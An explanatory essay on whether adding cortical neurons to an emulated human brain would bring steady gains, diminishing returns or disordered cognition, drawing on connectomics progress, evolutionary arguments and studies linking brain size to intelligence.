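# Adding cortical neurons to an emulated human brain and what brain-size evidence predicts

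## What a brain emulation is and what it would mean to add neurons to it

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its structure and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being. A living human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and is limited by the size of the skull and by the oxygen and glucose that blood can supply. Emulation attracts interest partly because it would remove these limits. Operators could in principle give an emulation more neurons, above all in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain on which most human reasoning and language depend. Whether that would bring steady gains in intelligence, diminishing returns or disordered cognition is an open question. Every answer so far is an extrapolation from people with large brains, other species, animals with altered brains or artificial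 neural networks.

### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write new entries in the right voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or would report that there was none.

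Adding neurons only makes sense if the model already has neurons, connected as they were in the original brain. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University announced in November 2026, falls outside the definition of a brain emulation because its model would contain no copy of anyone's neurons or wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model might predict brain activity very well, but enlarging it would not add neurons to an emulated brain.

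### Recording, wiring, modelling

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work. While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons, either with electrodes or with fluorescent proteins that light up when a cell is active. After it dies, they map the wiring. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map is called a connectome. Finally, researchers build a model with equations for each neuron, connected as in the map. They adjust the unknown quantities, such as how strong a synapse is or how fast a cell recovers after firing, until the model's activity matches the recordings.

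Mapping has moved fastest. In September 2026 an international team published the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, but the human brain has about half a million times as many. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". By 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of single synapses was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

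Recording of neural activity lags behind, and no one has captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover around half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and about a million neurons in the mouse, or 1 per cent of its brain. The obstacles in mammals are physical and may not be overcome soon, so modellers will probably have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. To learn how to do that, they need animals in which they can measure both a neuron's behaviour and these features. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project has recorded neural activity in a six-day-old zebrafish during several behaviours and then mapped the same animal's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, though the proofreading is unfinished.

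In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of about 140,000 fruit fly neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected that model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The company's technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is much more restrained. The model covers a handful of behaviours. Separately trained controllers move the legs, engineers set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

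That falls short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation. Their requirements include a complete and verified connectome, varied cell types, neurons with internal compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, and full plasticity, meaning that connections can strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear. Plasticity probably matters most for enlargement, because a model with frozen connections could never learn to use extra neurons, however many were added.

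Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons lists the model's shortcuts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though MRI cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. It had the right number of neurons but almost none of the detail that makes a brain a particular person's. Hardware also limits the size of an emulation, though less strictly than the skull limits a biological brain. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 processors even with the simplest neurons, that these would spend most of their time moving data, and extra neurons would increase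 the hardware needed.

He guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that AI will speed this up as much as it speeds up purely digital work, because so many of the steps involve handling tissue. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from many brains and without any particular person's memories. Emulating a specific individual, which is emulation in the full sense, is a further step.

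### The cortex and its partners

A neuron collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal, a brief electrical pulse, down a single long fibre called the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another neuron, the pulse releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A typical cortical neuron has several thousand synapses. Learning consists largely of changes in synapses, so most of what a person knows presumably lies in the pattern of connections rather than in the cells themselves.

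The cortex is a folded sheet two to four millimetres thick that would cover roughly a fifth of a square metre if spread flat. Most of it has six layers. Broadly, the fourth receives input from deeper in the brain, the layers above it exchange signals with other parts of the cortex, and the layers below it send output down to other structures. This plan repeats across the sheet with local variations, which anatomists use, together with connections and function, to divide the sheet into cortical areas. The number of areas depends on the criteria used. Brodmann's map of 1909 has about fifty, while a 2016 map made from brain scans has 180 in each hemisphere. Some areas deal directly with sight, hearing or touch, and some drive the muscles. The rest is association cortex, where information from several senses comes together. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, notes that neurons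 there have more synapses and more elaborate dendrites. Beneath the sheet lies the white matter, the long and mostly insulated axons that connect distant parts of the brain.

The cortex does little on its own. Nearly all sensory signals except smell reach it through the thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures near the middle of the brain, and every cortical area exchanges signals with some part of the thalamus. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in each hemisphere, take input from almost the whole cortex and send output back through the thalamus. They help select one action over others and learn from reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, also forms loops with the cortex. It adjusts the timing and accuracy of movements, and probably of some mental operations as well. Anyone who enlarges only the cortex therefore has to decide which cells in these other structures the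 new neurons will connect to.

The usual figures are 86 billion neurons in the whole brain and 16 billion in the cortex, with most of the others in the cerebellum, whose cells are tiny. The cortical figure is not very solid, since it comes from a 2009 study of four brains. Pittella compares it with three larger studies, with averages of 16.5 billion (111 brains), 21 billion (94 brains) and 10.2 billion (43 brains, published in 2023). The 16.5 and 21 billion averages come from stereology, in which researchers count neurons in sampled slices and scale up. For the other two averages, researchers dissolved the tissue and counted a sample of the loose cell nuclei. The choice of method can't fully explain the differences, because the dissolving technique produced both 16 billion and 10 billion.

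Cortical neuron counts also vary between individuals by about a factor of two or more within each of the larger studies, with ranges of 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion, and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of that spread may be counting error. If most of it is real, then in both stereological samples a person with an average cortex could gain 50% more neurons and still fall within the range of living people, but doubling the number would put them outside it.

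### Four ways to add neurons

"Adding neurons" can mean several different operations. The most conservative is to pack more neurons into existing areas. The primary visual area, for example, would keep its borders, its map of the visual field and its connections to the rest of the brain, but more neurons would process each point in the map. The added neurons would need room in living tissue, but in an emulation a neuron's position is only a number, so "density" means how many neurons share the same inputs and outputs.

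Extending the cortical sheet instead keeps the density the same and adds surface built from the same layered circuit, so existing areas become wider. But the new surface has nothing to represent at first. The eyes, for example, send no more information than before, so either the existing visual map has to stretch over the larger area or the added cortex has to take on another function.

A bolder step would be to add areas that the brain never had, each with its own pattern of connections and its own share of the thalamus. The old circuits could stay almost unchanged, except where new axons enter them. But someone would have to decide what each new area connects to, because no scan of the original brain contains that information.

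Finally, the operators could grow a larger brain from a simulated infancy instead of modifying the adult emulation. They would alter a model of early development so that it produced more cortical neurons, then let the brain learn in a simulated body through a simulated childhood. This requires far more science than the other operations, because an emulation of an adult brain only has to describe how the finished organ runs, not how it grew from a few cells.

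Packing, extending and adding areas all change an existing mind, whose memories and habits lie in the connections that the new neurons would join. Growing a larger brain from infancy makes a new person, even if the simulated genome comes from an existing one. People with large brains, large-brained species and most animals with experimentally enlarged cortex had their extra neurons before they had learned much, so they are fairly direct evidence about growing a larger brain from infancy. They are much weaker evidence about a forty-year-old emulation that receives several billion neurons overnight, where the result would also depend on how the neurons were inserted.

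### IQ, g and correlation

Most of the human evidence is expressed in the units of intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the test uses words, numbers or shapes. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind this pattern, and an IQ score estimates it. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about one in 44 scores above 130. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it is 0.5, people who are one SD above average on the first quantity are, on average, half an SD above average on the second, and the first statistically accounts for a quarter of the variance in the second (0.5 squared). Raising one would not necessarily raise the other, since something else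 may cause both. An emulation "with an IQ of 300" has no settled meaning, because IQ ranks people against other people, and on a normal curve fewer than one person in ten billion would reach even 200.

### Why people want larger emulations

The general case for brain emulation is scientific and medical. Zanichelli and colleagues mention studying perception and memory under full experimental control and testing psychiatric treatments faster. The case for enlargement comes more from worry about advanced AI. An emulated person would start with human values and a human way of thinking. With more neurons, that person might understand AI systems that ordinary people cannot, and help make them safe. This depends on the person's values surviving the enlargement, which nobody can promise if adding neurons might disorder their thinking.

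It also assumes that emulations arrive in time. Schons took up the subject largely to reduce the risks of AI but has become less certain of that motive because AI is moving so fast. Other critics think the research could do harm before it delivers any benefit. Researchers will understand parts of the brain, such as how the cortex learns, long before anyone can copy a whole one, and AI developers could use that knowledge at once. Some people who have looked at the budgets answer that neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and that emulation research is too small to change its pace. The worry seems to apply more to research on enlargement than to wiring maps, because AI developers would want a reliable method for turning extra cortex into extra intelligence.

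## Three predictions about a larger cortex

Steady gains, diminishing returns and disordered cognition are predictions about the shape of a curve that plots the difficulty and variety of the problems the emulation can solve against its number of cortical neurons. Whether gains look steady or diminishing depends on the unit used to count the added neurons. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) points out that giving an unchanged chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Each doubling of computing power therefore adds the same amount to the rating, while each extra processor adds less than the one before. Doublings are the more useful unit for brains because nobody proposes to add neurons one at a time.

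On the steady-gains view, each doubling of the cortex improves thinking about as much as the last one did. On the diminishing-returns view, each doubling improves it less than the last, until further growth is pointless. On the disordered-cognition view, the enlarged emulation thinks worse than the original because its memory, attention and perception no longer work together properly.

The arguments for these positions come from writing about AI, brain evolution and human enhancement. Most of them were not about an enlarged emulation, and nobody presented the positions as rivals.

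### Steady gains

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from how the body divides its energy. An animal can use ATP, the chemical fuel of its cells, in its brain, its immune system or any other organ. If a little more ATP for the immune system produced many more surviving offspring than the same amount for the brain, natural selection would favour animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the two benefits were about equal. In a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy should therefore bring roughly the same benefit wherever it is used.

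A mutation might make the brain more efficient, so that thinking which used to take 20% of the body's energy takes 19%. If extra neurons or extra thinking brought sharply diminishing returns, selection would then favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. In the human lineage, brains became more efficient, on Yudkowsky's account, but they also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and used more energy. He concludes that larger brains must have significantly improved cognition, and that better cognition must have significantly improved fitness. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may spend more on it in total, because each unit of money buys more light.

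In human evolution, though, brain size and algorithms changed together. Yudkowsky says the record reveals little about size alone, and in his summary of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he warns against reading hominid brain growth as direct evidence of how intelligence scales. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. He argues that if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time, since selection can alter the size of an organ quickly. His firmest conclusion is that steps up in intelligence don't, as a general rule, each require exponentially more hardware, because five million years of cognitive improvement did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

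This makes the argument harder to apply to emulations. An enlarged emulation would run the old algorithms on more neurons, at least at first, and the fossil record provides the least evidence about that case. Yudkowsky still expects a larger brain to help, partly because of an analogy with computers. If engineers split one processor into ten parts that can exchange only limited data, the parts never do better than the original on any problem and often do much worse. He infers that joining more computing elements into one mind should work better than dividing them among several. If we could hire a researcher with three times the cranial volume, he writes, "it would probably make quite a large difference". He admits to "considerable handwaving" on the related claim that researchers with four times the brain size would be worth more than four times as many researchers. He doesn't expect much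 from small increases. Some living people already have brains 25% larger than average, so an increase of that size can't automatically produce superintelligence.

A shorter argument for steady gains relies on differences between living people. A commenter signing as Carl at Econlib (2013) observed that intelligence varies with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to particular tasks, and that ten times as many neurons would be far beyond anything yet observed. The argument is that if more neurons help within the human range, and nothing special happens at its edge, more should help outside it too. But people with larger brains may score higher for some other reason, and the range may end where it does because something goes wrong there.

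In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) suggests that surgeons might raise a person's intelligence by implanting electrodes that record from neurons in one part of the cortex and wiring them to electrodes that stimulate neurons in another. Fast long-distance axons are thick, so a skull has room for only a limited number. They already fill a large share of the brain, which he takes as a sign that a shortage of connections constrained the brain's evolution. Artificial wires should need less space.

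Two of his further suggestions involve extra neurons. If the brain came to rely on the implanted wires, its own long axons might shrink from disuse and leave room for new neurons, if doctors could induce them to grow. Or engineers could connect the brain to neurons kept alive outside the skull, which would in theory "be like getting more brain". He also thinks a few tens of thousands of connections might have a large effect if they joined areas that now have almost no direct link. One of his examples is sending signals from the prefrontal cortex, an association area involved in planning, to the visual cortex, which might then pick out patterns in a person's thinking as it now does in what they see.

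Benson-Tilsen calls all of this "pure speculation" and raises most of the objections himself. The two halves of the brain already share more than 200 million axons, so a useful increase might take millions of electrodes, each of which could damage tissue. Neurons may already compute about as much as they can. The brain may already have every connection it can use. Good thinking may also depend more on learned technique than on hardware, though he doubts this because intelligence is partly heritable. The objection about electrodes doesn't apply to an emulation, where a new connection is only an entry in memory. The others still apply in full, because they concern what a brain can do with new connections once it has them.

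### Diminishing returns

Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that what a brain can do depends on how much information it can bring together and how fast. The number of possible links between its processing units rises roughly with the square of the number of units, and a growing brain cannot add links that quickly. Each unit therefore links directly to a smaller share of the others, signals take longer to arrive because distances are greater, and more of the new tissue has to be wiring. Extra units add less and less, and past a certain point the loss of integration outweighs what they contribute. Hofman puts that point at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human volume. He also writes that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which seems too strong given his estimate that the brain could more than double in size before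 its capacity peaked.

Hofman argues that heat and blood supply would probably not restrict the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size, and he doubts that childbirth sets the limit either. So the constraints that an emulation most obviously escapes are the ones he considers least pressing. Yudkowsky gives childbirth more weight. The width of the birth canal would explain why nobody is born with a triple-sized head, even if such a head would bring superintelligence. But he concedes that plenty of people with above-average heads are born without killing their mothers, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that recent evolution has not selected strongly for larger brains, and that the returns to brain size may have levelled off.

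Yudkowsky separates the effect of brain size on cognition from the effect of cognition on the number of surviving offspring. A hunter who can already outwit the average deer may gain no extra children by becoming cleverer. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky cites as reputedly the most intelligent person who ever lived, had one child. Either effect could have levelled off, and we can't tell which from the record. If only the reproductive payoff has levelled off, the recent standstill in brain size is no evidence against steady gains in intelligence, which are what the owner of an emulation would care about, but it is strong evidence against them if the cognitive payoff has levelled off.

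Returns can also diminish because one part of a system holds back the rest. Yudkowsky gives the example of a meal that needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on. Nine meals take 54 units: 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even if buns took no labour, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Operators who multiplied the neurons in the cortex but left the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum unchanged might likewise gain little.

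One can expect enlargement to work at first but stop working fairly soon. Eelco Hoogendoorn, another commenter at Econlib, bet that superhuman intelligence would come from "a genetically engineered supersized brain in a vat" sooner than from transistors, but thought any attempt to surpass the human mind would quickly run into "all kinds of physical limits".

### Disordered cognition

It is hard to find anyone who defends this prediction at length. Writers on emulation mention damage, but usually as a risk to manage or in connection with some other operation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, a mailing-list post, reports that the brain researcher William Calvin expected an uploaded person to run into "all kinds of problems". In Yudkowsky's account, Calvin was worried about the move into software, not about extra neurons. Yudkowsky proposed to look for the parts of the mind that work by searching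 through possibilities and "add power" to them, though he would keep backups and operate on a duplicate. Benson-Tilsen would switch on new connections a few at a time "to avoid mental damage". These precautions don't show that either writer expected damage, because people also take precautions against things they don't expect to happen.

Hofman comes closer, writing that primates with brains over 5 kilograms "may have a declining capability for neuronal integration" despite having more cortical neurons. But he is describing a loss of processing capacity in a hypothetical animal that evolved to that size, not confusion in a particular person. The most direct statement that more would be worse is again a blog comment. A reader signing as NZ argued at Econlib that evolution has fitted human attention to human tasks, and that lengthening people's working memory would hamper them as much as shortening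 it.

The best general argument for expecting disorder is the "evolutionary optimality challenge" that Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose in *The Wisdom of Nature*, though they do not expect disorder themselves, at least from modest growth. For any supposed improvement to human beings, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Evolution has produced organs far more complex than anything engineers can build, and doctors often fail even to repair them. If there is no good answer, the change therefore probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

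Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to the question of why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits for hunter-gatherers is worth having now. People may want something that evolution never selected for. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, gives contraception as an example. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, as with titanium bones and silicon chips.

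Bostrom and Sandberg apply the test to brain growth, which passes. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans, the old evolutionary compromise may be out of date. They give "a green light" to hypothetical treatments that would moderately increase brain growth in the womb or slightly prolong it in infancy, and they repeat this conclusion in the 2021 version. This approval covers modest growth at the start of life, the biological counterpart of growing a larger brain from a simulated infancy, but not a tenfold increase or new neurons in an adult.

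Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution about drugs that keep people awake, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that researchers understand poorly. If saving energy were its only function, these drugs would pass the test as easily as brain growth does. Brain size might be similar. If the present size also keeps signals fast, or keeps the cortex in proportion to the structures it works with, then cheap food and safe surgery answer only part of the challenge.

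Bostrom and colleagues argue that evolution's inability to write software doesn't explain why it never produced an enhancement that is possible in an emulation, if it could have produced the same trait another way. It certainly could have produced more cortical neurons. They think the rapid growth of the human brain suggests that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size. Yet selection for heavier brains was very weak during the Pleistocene, when most of that growth took place, with an estimated selection differential of only 0.0004 per generation. A modest enlargement therefore still requires an explanation of why evolution didn't produce it. A tenfold enlargement is different because a human body could hardly have carried such a brain, so its absence from nature is not evidence of how well it would think.

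The prediction of disordered cognition could be defended as follows. A brain works because its parts match one another in number, timing and sensitivity. Development produces that match and learning refines it. Evolution stopped adding cortical neurons even though simple ways to add them existed, and the extra food a larger brain needs and the difficulty of childbirth do not fully explain why. Operators who add neurons to one part of a finished brain will upset the match, and they won't know enough to restore it by hand. The weak point is the claim about food and childbirth, because those two limits may be the full explanation. But the claim about finished brains does not depend on that one, and it is the part of the argument that an adult emulation has most reason to fear.

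### What each expects at three sizes

None of these writers gives figures for a range of sizes, so the entries below are inferred from their premises.

| Prediction | 10% more cortical neurons | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | A slight improvement, well within the human range | A clear improvement | More than three times the gain from doubling, and probably abilities that no human has had |
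| Diminishing returns | A slight improvement | Some improvement, with the limit in sight | Little better than twice as many, and possibly worse |
| Disordered cognition | No change or mild trouble, depending on how the neurons go in | Worse than the original at some tasks | Too poorly coordinated to think as a person does |

Nearly all the evidence from living people concerns small differences in brain size, so it can't settle much about the effect of a much larger cortex. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first doubling of cortical neurons added 15 IQ points. If every further doubling added another 15, 10% more neurons would add about 2 points and ten times as many would add about 50. If each doubling added half as much as the one before, the gains would be about 3 and 27 points. The two predictions differ by less than a point at 10% and by 23 points at tenfold.

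Hofman estimates that the cortex and its white matter make up about 80% of the human brain. If volume grew in proportion to neuron number, doubling the cortex would give a brain of roughly 2,500 cubic centimetres, which is still below the size at which he thinks performance starts to fall. Ten times the cortex would give more than 11,000 cubic centimetres, over three times that size.

The three predictions can all be true of one brain at different sizes, because a curve can climb, flatten and then drop, as Hofman's does. They can also all be true at one size if the neurons are added in different ways. A child who grew up with twice the usual cortex might learn to use all of it, while an adult emulation that received the same number of extra neurons in an afternoon might become confused. Whether a larger cortex would be smarter therefore depends on how much larger it is and how the neurons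 were added.

### Where the predictions part

Brain size may not cause intelligence at all. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and test scores at only about 0.3, and he suggests that childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites might raise both. In other animals, a larger brain often serves purposes other than intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, but the cow isn't any smarter, and much of the extra tissue may go into running a bigger body. If neuron number has no effect of its own, the steady gains prediction fails at every size, and anyone hoping to improve an emulation should work on its algorithms.

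People who agree about biological brains may still disagree about emulations. Food, heat and childbirth no longer matter in an emulation, although hardware and electricity cost money. The volume of the wiring doesn't matter either, since a connection across the whole brain needs no more memory than one between neighbours. Operators can also change the conduction delays, but the original circuits adapted to the old delays, and shorter ones might disturb them. Each neuron must also still respond usefully to its inputs. Hofman's limit could therefore hold for all biological brains but not for emulations, or it could depend on constraints that software doesn't remove.

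The prediction that a larger cortex would cause disordered cognition depends on overgrowth itself being harmful. Some people with unusually large brains have serious neurological conditions, but the mutation that enlarged the brain may also have disturbed its wiring in ways unrelated to size. Operators could add neurons to an emulation without copying the mutation, which would avoid harm from its other effects but not harm from size itself.

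Even if none of these things is a problem, a mature brain may be unable to use the added neurons. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a published discussion of a plan to emulate human brains, one commenter writes that upgrading an emulation is "not trivial" but expects it to work. The plan's author, known as davidad, thinks that emulations made by any process known at the time would probably be unable to learn or form memories. If so, extra neurons could do harm by sending signals that the old circuits could not learn to interpret or ignore. Benson-Tilsen's advice to add connections a few at a time would not help then, because it relies on the brain adapting between steps.

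## Whether larger brains make people more intelligent

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. This is a reason to enlarge an emulation only if the extra brain tissue itself raises the scores.

### The size of the correlation

In 1991, the first researchers to compare MRI scans with IQ in healthy people reported a correlation of 0.51 among men, but they had scanned only 20 men. Most later studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 3.6 IQ points above average, and brain volume accounts for roughly 6% of the variance in IQ.

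A pooled figure depends on which studies analysts include and how they correct them, so Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the analysis with 432 defensible combinations of these choices. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were 0.26 or lower. They suspect that even 0.24 is too high, because published correlations averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, and early studies found stronger links than later ones. Two methods that adjust for missing weak results also reduce the figure to 0.20 or 0.21.

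Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argued that the correlation is about 0.40, for two reasons. First, the people in many samples differ less in IQ than the general population does, which weakens the correlation. If the scores in a sample spread 20% less than in the general population, a true correlation of 0.30 will look like 0.24. Second, many researchers measure intelligence badly. Gignac and Bates graded a set of tests as excellent if it had at least nine parts, covered at least three kinds of ability and took at least 40 minutes. After correcting for narrow range, they found correlations of 0.21 with fair tests, 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones, though the last figure comes from only 565 people.

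When Pietschnig and colleagues made the same choices with their larger collection of studies, they got 0.34. They too found higher correlations with better tests, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. Results from UK Biobank, a British health study of middle-aged and older volunteers, also depend on the test. Researchers who used only its two-minute, 13-question reasoning test found correlations of 0.18 and 0.19. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, estimated g from four tests and found 0.276 in 18,426 people. A correlation of around 0.3 between brain volume and g itself therefore seems more plausible than 0.40. Ageing can't be the main explanation for the correlation, although brains shrink and scores fall in old age, because Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in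 children and adolescents as well as in adults.

Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others. That may be right, but we can't infer from it what a large increase would do. Within each sex, one SD of brain size is only about 8% of the mean, and something that varies so little can't account for much of the difference between people, even if doubling it would have a large effect.

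### Brothers and sisters

Families differ in income, diet, schooling and ancestry, and any of these could produce a correlation between brain size and IQ. Comparing siblings removes the effect of whatever they share. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) tested whether the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ score. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had found no such tendency. In brain scans of 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, they found a correlation within families of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, they used head circumference instead of brain volume and found a correlation of 0.19.

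Comparing siblings also controls for marriage patterns. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, genes for high IQ and genes for large brains would, after some generations, turn up in the same families. The two traits would then be correlated in the population even if neither affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. As Lee and Morris (2025) explain, a child who inherits a gene for a larger brain is therefore no more likely to inherit an unrelated gene for higher IQ from elsewhere in the genome. Marriage patterns alone would not make the sibling with the larger brain tend to have the higher IQ.

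The correlation within families, 0.18, is lower than the 0.24 to 0.3 in the general population, so differences between families probably explain part of the population correlation. That part is perhaps a third, but the samples and corrections differ too much for a precise figure. The rest could still have causes other than brain size affecting intelligence. One sibling may have had a serious illness or a difficult birth that affected both brain and test score. A single gene might enlarge the brain and separately improve thinking. Or the more intelligent sibling might do things that make the brain grow.

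### Genes for brain size and genes for IQ

Genetic data can help show whether brain size affects intelligence or the reverse. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of sites where people's DNA differs to see which versions, or variants, are associated with more of a trait. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, at least a little. But a variant might raise IQ without changing brain size, for example by making synapses adjust more precisely. So if brain size affects intelligence, nearly all the variants for brain size should affect IQ in the matching direction, while the variants for IQ should match brain size much more loosely.

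*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) analysed brain volume in 47,316 people. Lee and Morris report that all 24 of the top variants for brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as volume. If the variants are independent, the odds of this by chance are about one in 17 million. Of 243 top variants for IQ, only 151 (62%) shifted brain volume in the same direction as IQ, though that is still more than the half expected by chance.

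Lee and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry using years of education instead of IQ. Their method uses variants across the whole genome, including those too weak to stand out individually. It gives a score of 0 if neither trait influences the other and 1 if one trait fully explains the genetic overlap. The score was 0.72 in favour of head size affecting education. These results make it hard to believe that the link exists mainly because intelligence affects brain size.

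According to Lee and Morris, larger studies of brain size have found more variants, and the perfect match weakens when researchers include them. One of the two studies they cite, by Grasby and colleagues in 2020, still found evidence that cortical structure influences intelligence, as *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* (2023) notes. Lee and Morris suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for whatever affects intelligence, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, some variants enlarge the brain without adding what matters, and an operator could likewise enlarge an emulated brain without making it more intelligent.

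The test could give the same asymmetric result even if brain volume had no effect on intelligence. Jansen and colleagues found 92 genes that brain volume and intelligence share, mostly involved in signals that control cell growth. If a growth signal makes the brain larger and separately makes its synapses work better, every variant that strengthens the signal would raise both volume and IQ. We therefore can't use the asymmetry to separate the effect of size from the effect of something that always accompanies it. An emulation could easily have one without the other, because adding neurons would not improve the synapses.

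### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation uses the same kind of data to estimate the size of the effect. Researchers treat the random inheritance of genes as an experiment that gives some people a slightly larger cortex. They divide each variant's effect on intelligence by its effect on the cortex. For example, if a variant adds 0.05 SD to cortical area and 0.0065 SD to intelligence, the ratio is 0.13. They then average the ratios over all the variants, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

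The method assumes that the variants affect the cortex, that they aren't correlated with an outside influence such as family wealth, and that they affect intelligence only through the cortex. The third assumption is the hardest to defend, because most genes do more than one thing. Statistical checks can detect a few variants with unusual ratios, or a general tendency for variants to have side effects in one direction, but not a growth signal whose side effects on thinking are always proportional to its effect on size.

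*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each extra SD of total cortical surface area raises intelligence by 0.13 SD (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.18), or about 2 IQ points. Cortical thickness had no detectable effect. This difference is relevant to an emulation because adding cortex is more like widening the cortical sheet than thickening it. Estimates for single regions were smaller and less certain.

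They also ran the analysis in reverse and found that intelligence seemed to increase cortical area, by 0.31 SD for each SD of intelligence. They take this as a sign of influence in both directions, with learning and experience shaping the cortex. The interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.49, and another explanation is possible. If area does affect intelligence, some genetic variants for intelligence will work by enlarging the cortex. For those variants, the reverse ratio is 1 divided by 0.13, or nearly 8. A few that the checks failed to remove would be enough to raise the average to 0.31, even if intelligence had no effect on the cortex.

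Feng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Early‑life head circumference is causally associated with adult executive function*, estimated a much smaller effect on executive function, the ability to hold a goal in mind, resist distraction and switch between tasks. One SD of cortical area raised executive function by 0.028, and they found no effect of executive function on cortical area. One SD of head circumference in infancy had about the same effect, 0.026. Executive function is not IQ, but two of the five tests used to measure it are among the four that Cox and colleagues used to estimate g.

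The choice of variants probably matters as much as the choice of outcome. Feng and colleagues removed every variant that earlier studies had linked to intelligence or education, along with any strongly linked to executive function. They did this to exclude genes that act on the cortex and on thinking separately. But if a larger cortex makes people more intelligent, the variants with the biggest effects on the cortex should also show up in studies of intelligence, and removing them discards some of the best evidence for the effect. The true effect on executive function could therefore be well above 0.028.

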